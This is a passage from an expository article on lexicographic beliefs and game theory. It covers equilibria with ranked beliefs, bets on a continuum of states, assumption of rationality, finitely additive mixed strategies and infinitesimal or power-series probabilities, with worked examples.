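The strategies and the later beliefs come from the same sequence, so they are consistent with each other. The proof for proper equilibrium is similar, with limits on mistakes that depend on how much they reduce the player's payoff. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* uses these results to show that a designer with finitely many mechanisms always has one that satisfies the paper's versions of perfection and properness.

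If we fixed the later beliefs in advance, an equilibrium might not exist. The following game, modelled on one in *Lexicographic probabilities and equilibrium refinements*, adds a third action to matching pennies.

| | Heads | Tails | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, −2 |

The column player never wants to pass, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose Heads and Tails with probability 1/2 each. The row player's first distribution leaves her indifferent between Heads and Tails. But if we require her second distribution to put probability 1 on Pass, Heads gives her (0, 1) and Tails gives her (0, 0), so she is no longer willing to choose Tails, and the game has no equilibrium. The fixed belief has the same effect as the fixed second payoff in Lahiri's version of matching pennies.

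If her second distribution instead gives Tails probability 1/3 and Pass probability 2/3, both of her actions have an expected payoff of 1/3 at that level. She remains indifferent, and the equilibrium survives with beliefs that have full support. Her two distributions have to overlap, as they do here at Tails, because a second distribution that shared no actions with the first could contain only Pass.

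The equilibrium therefore depends on a precise belief about an action she considers infinitely unlikely. The game gives her no independent reason to think that Pass is exactly twice as likely as Tails at the second level. She needs this ratio only because any other would make her prefer one of her own actions.

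## Beliefs about an opponent with a continuum of actions

Blume and colleagues proved their representation theorem for finitely many states, so it covers a player whose opponents have finitely many actions. If her opponent instead picks a number y from 0 to 1, she can still use an LPS to compare bets on y, taking expected payoffs under each distribution in turn. But if the LPS is a finite or countable list of distributions, she will be indifferent between some pairs of bets even though one weakly dominates the other.

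1. Under any one distribution, at most countably many numbers have positive probability, by the same count that limited the jumps of a utility function in the waterworks example: at most ten numbers can have a probability of 1/10 or more, and so on.
2. A finite or countable list of distributions therefore gives positive probability to at most countably many numbers in total. Since there are uncountably many numbers from 0 to 1, some number y* has probability zero at every level.
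3. Let bet f always pay 1, and let bet g pay 1 unless y = y*, when it pays 0. Then f weakly dominates g, but both have an expected payoff of 1 at every level.

An uncountable list of levels would avoid the problem. By the well-ordering theorem, we could put all the numbers from 0 to 1 in a transfinite list and give each number its own level, which assigns it probability 1. Any two different bets then differ at some first number on the list, so a weakly dominated bet always ranks below the bet that dominates it. But nobody can write such a list down, and the player would have to consider one of any two numbers infinitely more likely than the other.

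### Countably many actions and continuous payoffs

If the opponent chooses a whole number and payoffs are bounded, one extra level of beliefs is enough for a player to rank every action above those it weakly dominates. Her first distribution can be anything, such as certainty that he chooses 0. Her second can assign probability 1/2 to 0, 1/4 to 1, 1/8 to 2, and so on. If f weakly dominates g, then f's expected payoff is at least as high as g's under the first distribution and strictly higher under the second.

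Two levels are also enough for a continuum of actions if payoffs vary continuously with y. Let p₁ assign probability 1 to y = 0, and let p₂ be the uniform distribution, under which the probability of an interval is its length. Suppose f's payoff is never lower than g's and is higher at some y*. By continuity, f's payoff is also higher throughout some interval that contains y*, so f has a higher expected payoff under p₂. Its expected payoff under p₁ is at least as high as g's, so the player prefers f.

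For example, let f pay y and g pay 0. Both pay 0 at y = 0, so they tie under p₁. Under p₂ their expected payoffs are 1/2 and 0. The vectors are (0, 1/2) and (0, 0), so the player chooses f, although she is certain at the first level that the two bets will pay the same.

To see what goes wrong without continuity, let f always give a payoff of 1, and g give the same payoff except in a dip of width w around 1/2, where it falls linearly to 0 and rises linearly back to 1. The dip removes a triangle of area w/2.

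| Width of the dip | Vector for f | Vector for g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0.95) |
| 0.001 | (1, 1) | (1, 0.9995) |
| Only the point 1/2 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The player prefers f for every positive width, but when the dip shrinks to a single point the two bets tie.

The second distribution does not have to be uniform. It could give positive probability to every fraction and to no other number, because every interval contains a fraction. Every interval only needs positive probability at some level, which is the natural meaning of full support for a continuum. This condition is weaker than the finite version, in which every state has positive probability, and it guarantees admissibility only if payoffs are continuous. Continuity is a reasonable assumption for Cournot's firms, whose profits usually vary smoothly with quantities, but not for auctions or price competition, where a payoff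 can jump when two players choose the same number.

### Representation theorems for infinitely many states

So far we have taken the player's LPS as given. A separate question is which preferences over bets on infinitely many states have a lexicographic representation. Fishburn and LaValle (1998), in *Subjective expected lexicographic utility with infinite state sets*, developed a theory for this case with two new axioms. The theory combines ranked payoffs with ranked beliefs, so the utility of an outcome is a vector of finite length and the probability of a state is a matrix.

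With two coordinates, for instance, a state might have the matrix with rows (p, 0) and (q, r). An outcome with utilities (u₁, u₂) in that state contributes (pu₁, qu₁ + ru₂) to the value of an act. We add up these contributions over the states and compare the totals lexicographically.

Lavalle and Fishburn (1992), in *State-Independent Subjective Expected Lexicographic Utility*, examined the case where every outcome is available in every state. Each state is then either completely null or has a matrix with zeros above the diagonal and positive numbers on it. Since the first diagonal entry, p, is positive, any state that matters must matter at the first level, so a die landing on its edge could not serve only as a tie-breaker. The values of p must also have a finite total, so at most countably many numbers from 0 to 1 could matter individually.

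Cruz Sanchez (2016), in *Generalized Subjective Lexicographic Expected Utility Representation*, points out that the earlier extension to infinitely many states still has only finitely many levels. The 2016 theory allows even uncountably many. Each level is an event with its own probability distribution and utility function, so a person can be more cautious about catastrophes than about ordinary risks. Larger events take priority, so an act f is at least as good as g if, whenever g does better at some level, f does better at a level with a larger event.

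This generality has two drawbacks. First, Cruz Sanchez partly assumes the order of the levels, which Blume and colleagues derived from preferences. Second, with infinitely many levels, the comparison rule can fail to produce a weak order. Suppose acts f, g and h tie at the top level, and below it are levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, each more important than the one before. Act f does better than g at every odd level and worse at every even one. Each advantage is then overruled by a more important advantage for the other act, so f and g are indifferent under the rule. Let h be the same as f except for a slightly worse result at level 1. Then h is also indifferent to g, but f is better than h, so indifference is not transitive. An axiom excludes such cases by requiring the comparison rule to agree with the person's weak order.

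The other drawback is that the theory excludes events consisting of a single point. Another axiom requires that we can divide any non-empty event into finitely many pieces so small that changing an act on one piece never reverses a strict preference, and we can't divide the event "y is exactly 0.5". The theory cannot include every interval either, because its events are closed under countable intersections, and the intervals from 0.5 − 1/n to 0.5 + 1/n have only the number 0.5 in common. The bet g that pays less only at y* is therefore not an act in this theory. This restriction avoids the counting problem, but it also means that the theory does not cover ordinary bets on a number from 0 to 1.

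### Beliefs about beliefs

Infinite sets of states also arise in finite games when players reason about each other's beliefs. In the café game, Bob's choice depends on how likely he thinks Ann is to go to B. That probability can be any number from 0 to 1, so Ann has to form beliefs over a continuum of possible beliefs Bob might hold, even though he has only two actions.

Game theorists describe such beliefs using types. Each type of Ann or Bob specifies beliefs about the other player's action and type. With ranked beliefs, each type has an LPS over these action-type pairs. A type structure lists the possible types of both players. *Common Assumption of Rationality* (Keisler and Lee, 2023) shows that if every possible LPS whose levels are separate belongs to some type, both players must have uncountably many types.

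Lee (2012), in *Non-Redundant Borel Space of Lexicographic Expected Utility Preferences*, identifies a difficulty with building such structures. As with Ann's hypotheses about the coin, mixing some of p₁ into p₂ does not change the preferences that (p₁, p₂) represents, so if the two distributions differ, the same preferences have uncountably many descriptions. This doesn't matter when we study one player's choices, but if Ann's states include Bob's LPS, she may treat two descriptions of the same preferences as different states.

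Giving one state two labels undermines the requirement that levels share no states. In one of Lee's examples, 1 and 1′ label the same state. The first level's distribution gives 1 and 3 probability 1/2 each, and the second level's gives 2 and 1′ probability 1/2 each. The levels formally share no states, but we can't read the second distribution as what the player would believe after a surprise, because 1′ is the same state as 1, to which she already gave probability 1/2.

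Lee proves that we can choose, for each preference, one of the shortest LPSs that represent it, in a way that makes probabilities over the chosen systems well defined. The axiom of choice guarantees that some selection exists, but not that it has this property. With this property, we can repeat the construction for beliefs about beliefs about beliefs, and so on.

### Assuming that an opponent is rational

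Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008), in *Admissibility in Games*, use types to study players who avoid weakly dominated actions and expect each other to do so. They call a player rational if her lexicographic probability system (LPS) has full support and her action is optimal under it. Full support means that Ann never entirely rules out Bob being irrational, so she cannot believe in his rationality in the usual sense, which would make his irrationality Savage-null. Instead, she "assumes" his rationality, which means roughly that she considers it infinitely more likely than his irrationality.

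More precisely, a player with a full-support LPS assumes an event E if there is some level such that:

- Every distribution up to and including that level gives E probability 1.
- Every later distribution gives E probability 0.
- Every part of E has positive probability at some level, where a part is any non-empty overlap between E and an open set, such as an interval without its end points.

With finitely many states, the third condition follows from the other two, but with a continuum it does not. In the LPS above, the first distribution puts probability 1 on y = 0 and the second is uniform. The player assumes that y = 0 but not that y is either 0 or 1/2, even though the first distribution gives this larger event probability 1 and the second gives it probability 0. The third condition fails because a small interval around 1/2 contains no other point of the event, and 1/2 has probability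 0 under both distributions.

So a player can assume an event without assuming a larger event that contains it. Brandenburger and colleagues give an example in which this happens for another reason. The player's first distribution is uniform from 0 to 1, and her second gives the numbers 2 and 3 probability 1/2 each. She assumes that the number is between 0 and 1, but not that it is either between 0 and 1 or equal to 2, because she can take 2 into account only by using her second distribution, and then she must take 3 into account as well.

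They also require the levels of an LPS to be separate. With infinitely many states, this means that each distribution gives probability 1 to some set that all the others give probability 0. Dekel and colleagues' objection to separate levels applies here too.

### Repeated elimination

If Ann avoids weakly dominated actions and Bob assumes this, some of his actions may become poor choices, which may in turn affect what she chooses. The following game has the same pattern as one that Brandenburger and colleagues use. Ann chooses the row.

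| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **Middle** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Up weakly dominates Middle for Ann. Once we eliminate Middle, Right weakly dominates Left for Bob, because Right is better against Down and the two tie against Up. Once we also eliminate Left, Down is better than Up for Ann. Only (Down, Right) survives these three rounds.

The players can reach the same result by reasoning about each other:

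1. If Ann is rational, she never chooses Middle. She chooses Up if she mainly expects Left, and Down if she mainly expects Right.
2. If Bob assumes that Ann is rational, his LPS must give Down positive probability before Middle. He is indifferent when she chooses Up, so the possibility of Down makes him choose Right.
3. If Ann assumes that Bob is rational and that he reasons in this way, she expects Right and chooses Down.

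The second step depends on which types Bob considers. If he considered only a type of Ann who expects Left, Down would be as irrational for her as Middle. He could then consider Middle infinitely more likely than Down and choose Left. Ann would choose Up, and both players could assume each other's rationality at every order.

Brandenburger and colleagues avoid this dependence by using a complete type structure, which contains a type for every LPS with full support and at least one type without full support. They require the latter because a player who considers everything possible should also consider that her opponent might not do so. They prove that in such a structure, the actions left after one round of elimination are those of rational players, the actions left after two rounds are those of rational players who assume each other's rationality, and so on for any finite number of rounds.

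In an incomplete structure, common assumption of rationality can lead to a different result. The actions then form a self-admissible set. No action in the set is weakly dominated, either in the whole game or when the opponent uses only actions in the set. If an action in the set is equivalent to a mixture of others, those others must belong to the set too. The game above has three such sets: (Up, Left), Up with either of Bob's actions, and (Down, Right). For every self-admissible set of a finite game, some type structure leads to exactly that set, so the result depends on what the players know about each other before the game.

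### Running out of levels

Every finite game needs only finitely many rounds of elimination, but the number varies from game to game. The obvious candidate for a single condition that covers all games is that both players are rational, assume each other's rationality, assume that the other assumes it, and so on without end. Brandenburger and colleagues prove that this condition cannot hold in any complete type structure where beliefs vary continuously with types, except in games where the players' own choices never affect their payoffs.

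Let b₁ be the event that Bob is rational, b₂ the event that he is rational and assumes that Ann is rational, and so on. Each event is contained in the one before, and in such a structure some open set meets the earlier event but not the later one. Ann therefore cannot assume two of these events at the same level. She needs at least ten levels to assume the first ten events and infinitely many to assume them all, but her LPS has only finitely many.

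Adding an endless list of later levels would not help. Ann would have to put failures of b₁ last, failures of b₂ before them, failures of b₃ before those, and so on. These levels have no earliest member, so two acts could differ at all of them without a first difference to decide between the acts.

Keisler and Lee show that common assumption of rationality is possible in some complete structures where beliefs do not vary continuously with types. Whenever it is possible in a complete structure, the players' actions are exactly those that survive repeated elimination. But they build a separate structure for each game and leave open whether a single structure could work for all games with the same actions.

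Keisler and Lee also show that common assumption of rationality can become impossible without a change in any type's beliefs. They start from a structure that permits it and add open sets. An event then has more parts that need positive probability, so a player must be more cautious before assuming it. With enough extra open sets, beliefs become continuous and common assumption becomes impossible. This changes the explanation of the impossibility, which had seemed to arise because players with so many possible beliefs knew too little about each other.

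Other replies change the definition of assumption or the description of beliefs. As Keisler and Lee report:

- Yang (2015) counts as parts of an event only those that we can describe by Bob's actions. There are finitely many of these, and common assumption is then possible even with continuous beliefs.
- Lee (2016) keeps the original definition but allows hierarchies of beliefs that no lexicographic type structure can represent.
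- Dropping the requirement of separate levels is not enough on its own, because Dekel and colleagues proved a version of the impossibility result without it.

Emiliano Catonini and Nicodemo De Vito weaken the idea further with what they call cautious belief. De Vito's *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* (2025) applies it to finite sequential games, using conditional probabilities that may be infinitesimal. A player cautiously believes an event if she considers every opposing strategy in it infinitely more likely than all the strategies outside it combined. She keeps believing the event as long as the moves she sees are consistent with it. The resulting strategies are again those that survive repeated elimination.

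All these replies concern games with infinitely many types but finitely many actions. Yang's solution would not carry over directly to an opponent who picks y from 0 to 1. If each action counted as a part, Ann would have to give positive probability to uncountably many numbers to assume that y lies in an interval.

Infinite action sets cause difficulties even for ordinary beliefs. In finite games, the actions consistent with common belief in rationality are those that survive repeated elimination of actions that are never a best reply. *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* (Zoble, 2025) extends this result to many games with infinite action sets and discontinuous payoffs. But if the continuum hypothesis is true, some game with bounded payoffs has an action that survives elimination even though it is inconsistent with common belief in rationality. Other axioms of set theory,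 which conflict with the axiom of choice, rule out such games.

### A continuous game without an admissible equilibrium

Every finite game has a lexicographic Nash equilibrium in which the players' beliefs have full support. With a continuum of actions, such an equilibrium may not exist even if payoffs are continuous. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, describe a game in which two players each choose a number from 0 to 1, and each wants to choose half of the other's number. If either chooses 0, both get 0. The following payoffs fit this description. A player who chooses a against b gets

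a if a is at most b/2, and b(1 − a)/(2 − b) otherwise.

A number above 1/2 is never a best reply to an opponent who might choose a positive number. If neither player chooses a number above 1/2, neither should choose one above 1/4, and so on. So the only equilibrium in ordinary mixed strategies is for both to choose 0.

But 1/2 weakly dominates 0, because it gives a higher payoff against every positive number and the same payoff against 0. Since payoffs are continuous, any player whose LPS has full support prefers 1/2 to 0. The strategies in a lexicographic Nash equilibrium must form a Nash equilibrium, and the only Nash equilibrium of this game requires playing 0, so no lexicographic Nash equilibrium has full support.

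If the players can choose only multiples of 1/n, there is an equilibrium in which both choose 1/n, and this is each player's only best reply. As n grows, these equilibria approach (0, 0), but the action 0 is weakly dominated. This cannot happen in the proof for finite games, because there the limit cannot introduce a new action.

### Finitely additive mixed strategies

Khan and colleagues respond by allowing more mixed strategies. Ordinary probabilities are countably additive, so the probability of a countable collection of disjoint events is the sum of their probabilities. A finitely additive probability has to satisfy this only for finite collections. It can, for example, describe a player who chooses a number "just above 0", by giving probability 1 to every interval (0, ε) with ε > 0 and probability 0 to every single number.

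Similarly, the waterworks manager had no best reply when she could choose any purity below 1 but not 1 itself. If she chooses "just below 1", her expected payoff is 1, and no single purity gives her more.

Khan and colleagues prove that a game always has an equilibrium in finitely additive mixed strategies if its payoffs are bounded real numbers. The players and their actions can form sets of any size, and the payoffs need not be continuous. For a game with finitely many players, the idea of the proof is as follows:

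1. Restrict each player to a finite set of actions. By Nash's theorem, this finite game has an equilibrium.
2. Enlarge the finite sets step by step so that every action eventually appears. For an uncountable set this requires a generalisation of an ordinary sequence.
3. The set of finitely additive probabilities is compact, so the equilibria have a limit. Expected payoffs converge too, even if payoffs are discontinuous, and every action that could have upset the limit was already available in the finite games.

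The limits can also respect weak dominance. Khan and colleagues repeatedly eliminate weakly dominated actions from the finite games, then take limits of the remaining equilibria. In the game of halves, this gives an equilibrium in which both players choose just above 0 and the action 0 itself has probability zero.

Expected payoffs do not explain why the players avoid 0. Against an opponent who chooses just above 0, every action, including 0, has an expected payoff of 0. In each finite game, the smallest positive number is strictly better than 0, but the difference vanishes in the limit. The equilibrium is admissible because of how Khan and colleagues select it, whereas in a lexicographic probability system (LPS), the reason to avoid 0 would appear in a later coordinate.

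Finite additivity also doesn't solve the original counting problem. Finitely additive distributions still cannot give positive probability to uncountably many numbers, because the first step of the counting argument adds only finitely many probabilities at a time. The theorem also doesn't cover ranked payoffs. Fishburn's inspector and smuggler have two actions each, and with finitely many actions every finitely additive mixed strategy is an ordinary one, so their game still has no equilibrium.

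The result of a game may also depend on which finite games we use to approximate it. In a game that Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published in 1957, two players each divide one unit of force between two battlefields, and player 2 has an extra half unit fixed at the second. Whoever has more force on a battlefield wins it. Sion and Wolfe showed that this zero-sum game has no equilibrium, even an approximate one, in ordinary mixed strategies. In the finite versions, the equilibrium depends on the largest amount below one half that each player can put on the first battlefield. If this amount is the same for both, each player chooses it with probability 1/5, and player 1's expected payoff is 0.4. If player 2 can come closer to one half, player 1 puts either nothing or the whole unit on the first battlefield, and player 1's expected payoff falls to 1/3. Khan and colleagues conclude that a continuum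 of actions does not fully specify a game until we say which finite games it stands for.

### Moves in sequence

Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026), in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games*, keep ordinary probabilities and restrict the games instead. The usual definition of sequential equilibrium relies on strategies that give every action positive probability, which is impossible with uncountably many actions. They require only that every nonempty open set of actions has positive probability. As with the two-level LPS, this is enough if payoffs are continuous, because actions close to a good action then give nearly the same payoff.

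Payoffs alone are not enough in games with several moves, because information can also change abruptly. In one example, Ann chooses a number a from 0 to 1 while Bob chooses b, which is 0 or 1. Ann then learns the product ab and guesses b. She loses a, plus 1 if her guess is wrong, and Bob gets 1 if it is wrong. Any positive a, however small, reveals b, but a = 0 reveals nothing. If a is positive, Ann does better by lowering it. If she chooses 0, Bob can make her guess wrong half the time, so she would do better with a small positive a. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium in ordinary mixed strategies. With finitely additive strategies, Ann can choose a just above 0 and always guess correctly at an expected loss of 0.

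Greinecker and colleagues exclude such games by requiring players to observe earlier actions through noisy signals whose probabilities vary continuously with those actions. They prove that sequential equilibria exist under this condition and are always Nash equilibria. In ordinary finite games, their definition gives the same strategies as the standard one.

The condition fails when a player observes exactly which action an opponent chose from a continuum. Each possible action then produces its own signal, and a single underlying distribution would have to give every signal positive probability, which is impossible by the counting argument. The theorem therefore does not apply when the waterworks manager announces an exact purity before the mayor decides, but it could apply if the mayor had only a noisy measurement.

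Greinecker and colleagues object to finitely additive strategies because nobody can construct an explicit example of one that is not countably additive. Khan and colleagues answer this kind of concern by working with the finite games that approximate the limit. But neither theorem gives the players ranked beliefs, and sequential equilibrium does not require admissibility even in finite games. In the game of halves, where the players move once, simultaneously, the weakly dominated equilibrium (0, 0) is still sequential.

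## Infinitesimal numbers in place of vectors

We can give each option a single number from a larger number system instead of several real numbers. The formula a + εb misranks some pairs for every positive real ε, but it ranks all pairs correctly when ε is a positive infinitesimal.

We can build such numbers from polynomials in a symbol ε, such as 3 − 2ε + ε². We call a polynomial positive if it is positive for all small enough positive real values of ε, and we call one polynomial greater than another if the first minus the second is positive. Then ε is positive, and r − ε is positive for every positive real r, so ε is smaller than every positive real number.

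When ε is small, the first non-zero coefficient determines the sign of a polynomial. The difference between a + εb and a′ + εb′ is

(a − a′) + ε(b − b′),

which is positive if a is greater than a′, or if a = a′ and b is greater than b′. This is the lexicographic order on pairs. For example, (0.501, 0) ranks above (0.5, 1000) because 0.001 − 1000ε is positive for every real ε below one millionth. The number x + εb therefore represents the waterworks manager's ranking.

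We also include ratios of polynomials, ordered by the same rule, so that we can divide. They form an ordered field, which is a number system with the usual arithmetic and an order compatible with it. An ordered field is Archimedean if adding any positive number to itself enough times gives a number greater than 1. This field is non-Archimedean because ε, 2ε, 3ε and so on are all less than 1.

### The die bets as single numbers

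We can combine the bettor's beliefs about faces, p₁, and edges, p₂, into a single belief, (1 − ε)p₁ + εp₂. Each face then has probability (1 − ε)/6 and each edge ε/12. Bet x pays $v on face 1, and bet y pays $1 on face 2 or any edge. At v = 1, their expected payoffs are:

- (1 − ε)/6 = 1/6 − ε/6 for x;
- (1 − ε)/6 + 12 × ε/12 = 1/6 + 5ε/6 for y.

She prefers y by exactly ε. At v = 1.01, x gains 0.01(1 − ε)/6 on the faces, which is more than ε, so she prefers x.

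The coefficients give the vectors (1/6, −1/6) and (1/6, 5/6), whereas her lexicographic probability system (LPS) gave (1/6, 0) and (1/6, 1). The ranking is the same, because we have only subtracted the first coordinate from the second.

With vectors, no prize v made her indifferent between the bets, but with infinitesimals she is indifferent at v = 1 + 6ε/(1 − ε). Nobody can pay her this amount, because it is not a real number of dollars.

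### The 1991 theorem with infinitesimals

Blume and colleagues prove a second representation theorem for their conditional Archimedean axiom, using the version of state independence that rules out Savage-null events. A person satisfies the axioms if and only if there are a real-valued utility function u and a probability p, with positive values in some non-Archimedean field, such that she ranks each act x by the single number

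Σ p(ω)u(x_ω).

The usual formula for conditional probability now works for every non-empty event. With three levels, the die bettor's belief is (1 − ε − ε²)p₁ + εp₂ + ε²p₃, where p₃ covers the corners. If she learns that the die landed on an edge or a corner, the probability of a particular edge becomes

(ε/12)/(ε + ε²) = 1/(12(1 + ε)),

which is infinitesimally less than 1/12. She does not have to discard any levels.

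Independence also becomes a matter of multiplying probabilities. If each of two opponents independently goes to café C by mistake with probability ε, the probability that both do is ε², and the probability that only the first does is ε(1 − ε). The LPS for such opponents had a level that was not a product distribution.

Uniqueness is harder to state than for an LPS. The theorem guarantees only that two probabilities representing the same preferences differ by an infinitesimal at each state. Such differences can matter, as an example from Halpern, adapted here to the cafés, shows. Suppose each opponent still makes a mistake with probability ε, but both do so with probability ε³ instead of ε². The mistakes are no longer independent. Both beliefs correspond to the same LPS, however, so the player ranks all bets with real payoffs as before, and her choices between them cannot reveal which belief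 she holds.

The proof also needs less familiar tools. For any finite set of acts, an ordinary real-valued function can represent the person's ranking, and Blume and colleagues sketch how an ultrafilter combines these functions into one. An ultrafilter classifies every subset of some collection as large or negligible. Exactly one of a set and its complement is large, any set that contains a large set is large, and the overlap of two large sets is large.

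### Hammond's smaller field

Mathematicians can also use an ultrafilter to construct the hyperreals. Each hyperreal comes from a sequence of real numbers, and one is greater than another if its terms are greater at a set of positions that the ultrafilter counts as large. Hammond (1997), in *Non-Archimedean Subjective Probabilities in Decision Theory and Games*, argues that this system is too rich and too hard to interpret for decision theory. The ultrafilter must treat every finite set of positions as negligible. If we sort the positions by their remainder after division by 1,000, exactly one group is large, and the other 999 are negligible even when combined.

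Hammond prefers the smallest system that meets the theory's needs. We add probabilities to combine separate events, multiply them for lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries, and divide them to find conditional probabilities. We also need an order to compare expected utilities. The smallest ordered field that contains the real numbers and an infinitesimal is the field of ratios of polynomials described above.

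Myerson's conditional probability systems do not meet the requirement about multiplication. Suppose a lottery yields c with probability zero and otherwise leads to a second lottery, which yields b with probability zero and otherwise a. Then a has probability one, but the two lotteries do not determine whether b or c is more likely if a does not occur. Infinitesimal probabilities do determine this. If the first lottery yields c with probability ε² and the second yields b with probability ε, then b is infinitely more likely than c.

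Hammond also makes the person's probabilities unique by including lotteries with known infinitesimal chances. In the café example, we could ask the player to choose between a prize if both opponents make a mistake and a ticket that wins the same prize with probability ε². She is indifferent if her own probability of two mistakes is ε², and prefers the ticket if it is ε³. But this uniqueness depends on tickets that nobody could issue.

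For the main theorem, Hammond enlarges the field to include infinite power series, such as 1 + ε + ε⁴ + ε⁹ + ..., much as the real numbers fill the gaps between fractions. Convergence is stricter in this field than in the real numbers. For example, the sequence 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... does not converge to 0, because every term is greater than ε.

In this larger field, each state's probability is a power series in ε, and so is the expected utility of each lottery. We compare two expected utilities by comparing their coefficients in order, starting with the real parts. Hammond's representation is therefore also lexicographic, with a possibly infinite list of coordinates.

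### Where the approaches separate

Halpern counts two descriptions of a person's beliefs as equivalent if they give the same ranking of all bets with real payoffs. With finitely many states, every LPS is equivalent to some infinitesimal probability, and vice versa. This slightly strengthens the 1991 result, which left open whether the infinitesimal probability that replaces an LPS depends on the person's utility function.

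Conditional systems are less expressive even with finitely many states, as the example of Ann's possibly biased coin showed. In 1994, Vann McGee matched these systems with infinitesimal probabilities by ignoring infinitesimal differences between conditional probabilities, and concluded that "these two approaches amount to the same thing". Halpern objects that this treats a fair coin the same as one that lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε, although the two beliefs lead to different bets.

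With infinitely many states, every LPS still has an equivalent infinitesimal probability, even if the list of levels is transfinite. But some infinitesimal probabilities have no equivalent LPS. In one of Halpern's examples, someone picks a whole number, and every number is equally likely. A set of n numbers has probability nε, and a set that leaves out only n numbers has probability 1 − nε. No LPS gives the same ranking of bets:

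1. The person is indifferent between $1 on 0 and $1 on any other number, so all numbers must have the same probability at each level.
2. She prefers $1 on 0 to nothing, so this probability must be positive at some level.
3. If it is greater than 1/N, then N numbers together have a probability greater than 1, which is impossible.

Vectors can still represent these bets. A bet of $1 on a set of n numbers gets (0, n), and a bet on a set that leaves out n numbers gets (1, −n). But the second coordinate is a count, not an expected payoff under a probability distribution. With finitely many states, we could convert such a coordinate into an expected payoff by adding a multiple of the first coordinate and rescaling. That doesn't work here because the first coordinate is 0 for every finite set, so the second would still grow without limit as n increases.

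This example is not countably additive, because each number has probability zero at the first level. Requiring countable additivity restores the link between conditional systems and LPSs. Wolfgang Spohn proved in 1986 that the two correspond exactly, provided that each later distribution in the LPS gives probability 1 to a set that all the earlier ones give probability zero.

Infinitesimal probabilities remain more general even with countable additivity. Halpern gives an example with the probabilities

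1/2 + ε, 1/4 − ε, 1/8 + ε/2, 1/16 − ε/2, 1/32 + ε/4, ...

The real parts form an ordinary distribution, but some coefficients of ε are negative. We cannot make them all nonnegative by adding a single multiple of the real parts, because the multiple would have to be at least 4 at the second state, 8 at the fourth, 16 at the sixth and so on.

Infinite sums also behave oddly in these fields. The numbers 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on have no least upper bound, because 1 − ε is above them all, and so is the smaller number 1 − 2ε. Halpern therefore takes limits separately for each coefficient, but preferences can then jump. Suppose the first two states have probabilities 1/3 − ε and 1/3 + ε, and the rest have 1/6, 1/12, 1/24 and so on. A bet on the first state is better than a bet on any finite number of the states after the second, but worse than a bet on all of them. An LPS can produce the same jump,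 so neither approach restores the continuity that the existence of a Nash equilibrium depends on.

### Probabilities from finite samples

Brickhill and Horsten (2018), in *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability*, study infinitesimal probabilities built from finite samples of states. In each sample, the probability of an event is its share of the sample, and the states may have real-valued weights. An ultrafilter on the samples then combines these shares into one number. Every state has a positive probability if, for each state, the set of samples that include it belongs to the ultrafilter.

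This method works for a continuum of states. If an opponent picks a number from 0 to 1, every number can have a positive infinitesimal probability, which no countable list of ordinary distributions can achieve. But the result depends on the ultrafilter. The probability that the opponent picks a number below 1/2 is 1/2 for some ultrafilters and 2/3 for others.

Since the weights are real numbers, no single state can be infinitely more likely than another. To represent the die, we must replace each face and each edge with infinitely many points. We then use samples that contain the same number of points from every face and the same number from every edge. If a sample has n points from each edge, it has more than n² from each face. A sample with 100 points from each edge therefore has over 10,000 from each face, so an edge is less than 1% as likely as a face. As the samples grow, this ratio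 becomes infinitesimal.

Brickhill and Horsten use this construction to prove that every Popper function, a type of conditional probability system, is infinitesimally close to one of their probabilities. The converse holds for any of their probabilities that is positive for every non-empty event. Halpern's objection to McGee applies here too, because this match leaves out infinitesimal differences that can affect choices. Brickhill and Horsten accept that their probabilities make finer distinctions, but note that one could argue our intuitions do not justify so much detail.

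They also show that the values of these probabilities have a lexicographic order. This answers a worry that two values might differ without a largest degree of infinitesimality at which they differ. The result is compatible with Halpern's examples because the coordinates need not come from probability distributions, as with the pairs (0, n) and (1, −n).

### Coherent preferences as power series

*Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (Pedersen and Alexander, 2025) starts from preferences between gambles that assign a real payoff to every state. There can be any number of states, and payoffs can be unbounded.

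They require preferences to be coherent. Suppose a person makes finitely many trades, in any positive amounts, each time receiving a gamble she likes at least as much as the one she gives up. Her preferences are incoherent if the gambles she gives up together pay at least as much in every state as those she receives, and either she strictly preferred the gamble she received in at least one trade or she made a definite loss. If a definite loss means ending up with a weakly dominated total, coherence includes admissibility.

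Their theorem covers any complete and transitive ranking of a set of gambles that includes all constant gambles and all sums and real multiples of its members. The ranking is coherent if and only if expected payoffs in some ordered field containing the real numbers represent it. They also prove that any coherent preferences, even incomplete ones, can extend to a larger set of gambles without losing coherence.

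The field can consist of formal power series, which are sums of real coefficients times powers of ε that we compare without asking whether they converge. The construction resembles the one behind Hausner's theorem:

1. Treat gambles as the same if the person is indifferent between them.
2. Put two gambles in the same class if some multiple of each outweighs the other, ignoring whether they are gains or losses.
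3. Give each class its own power of ε. By a theorem of Hans Hahn, we can then write each gamble as a series in these powers.
4. Add enough other exponents that we can multiply and divide the series.

In any series, the exponents with non-zero coefficients are well-ordered, so two different series have a first exponent at which their coefficients differ. The gamble whose series has the larger coefficient at that exponent is better, so the comparison is lexicographic. If there is only one class, each series is a real number, and gambles are compared by their ordinary expected payoffs.

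The exponents of ε do not have to be whole numbers. Halpern describes someone who considers each whole number infinitely more likely than all the smaller ones. An LPS would need to put the level for each number before the levels for all smaller numbers, so it would have no first level. Infinitesimals can represent these beliefs by giving 0, 1, 2 and so on the probabilities ε, ε^(1/2), ε^(1/3) and so on. Each probability is infinitely larger than the one before, and the expected value of any bet on finitely many numbers still has a first term. By Pedersen and Alexander's extension result, these preferences extend coherently to all gambles on the whole numbers.

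Pedersen and Alexander also show that suitable probabilities exist for any weak order of the individual states by likelihood. These orders include ω₁, the ranking that no countable list of real coordinates can represent.

### Reach in infinite games

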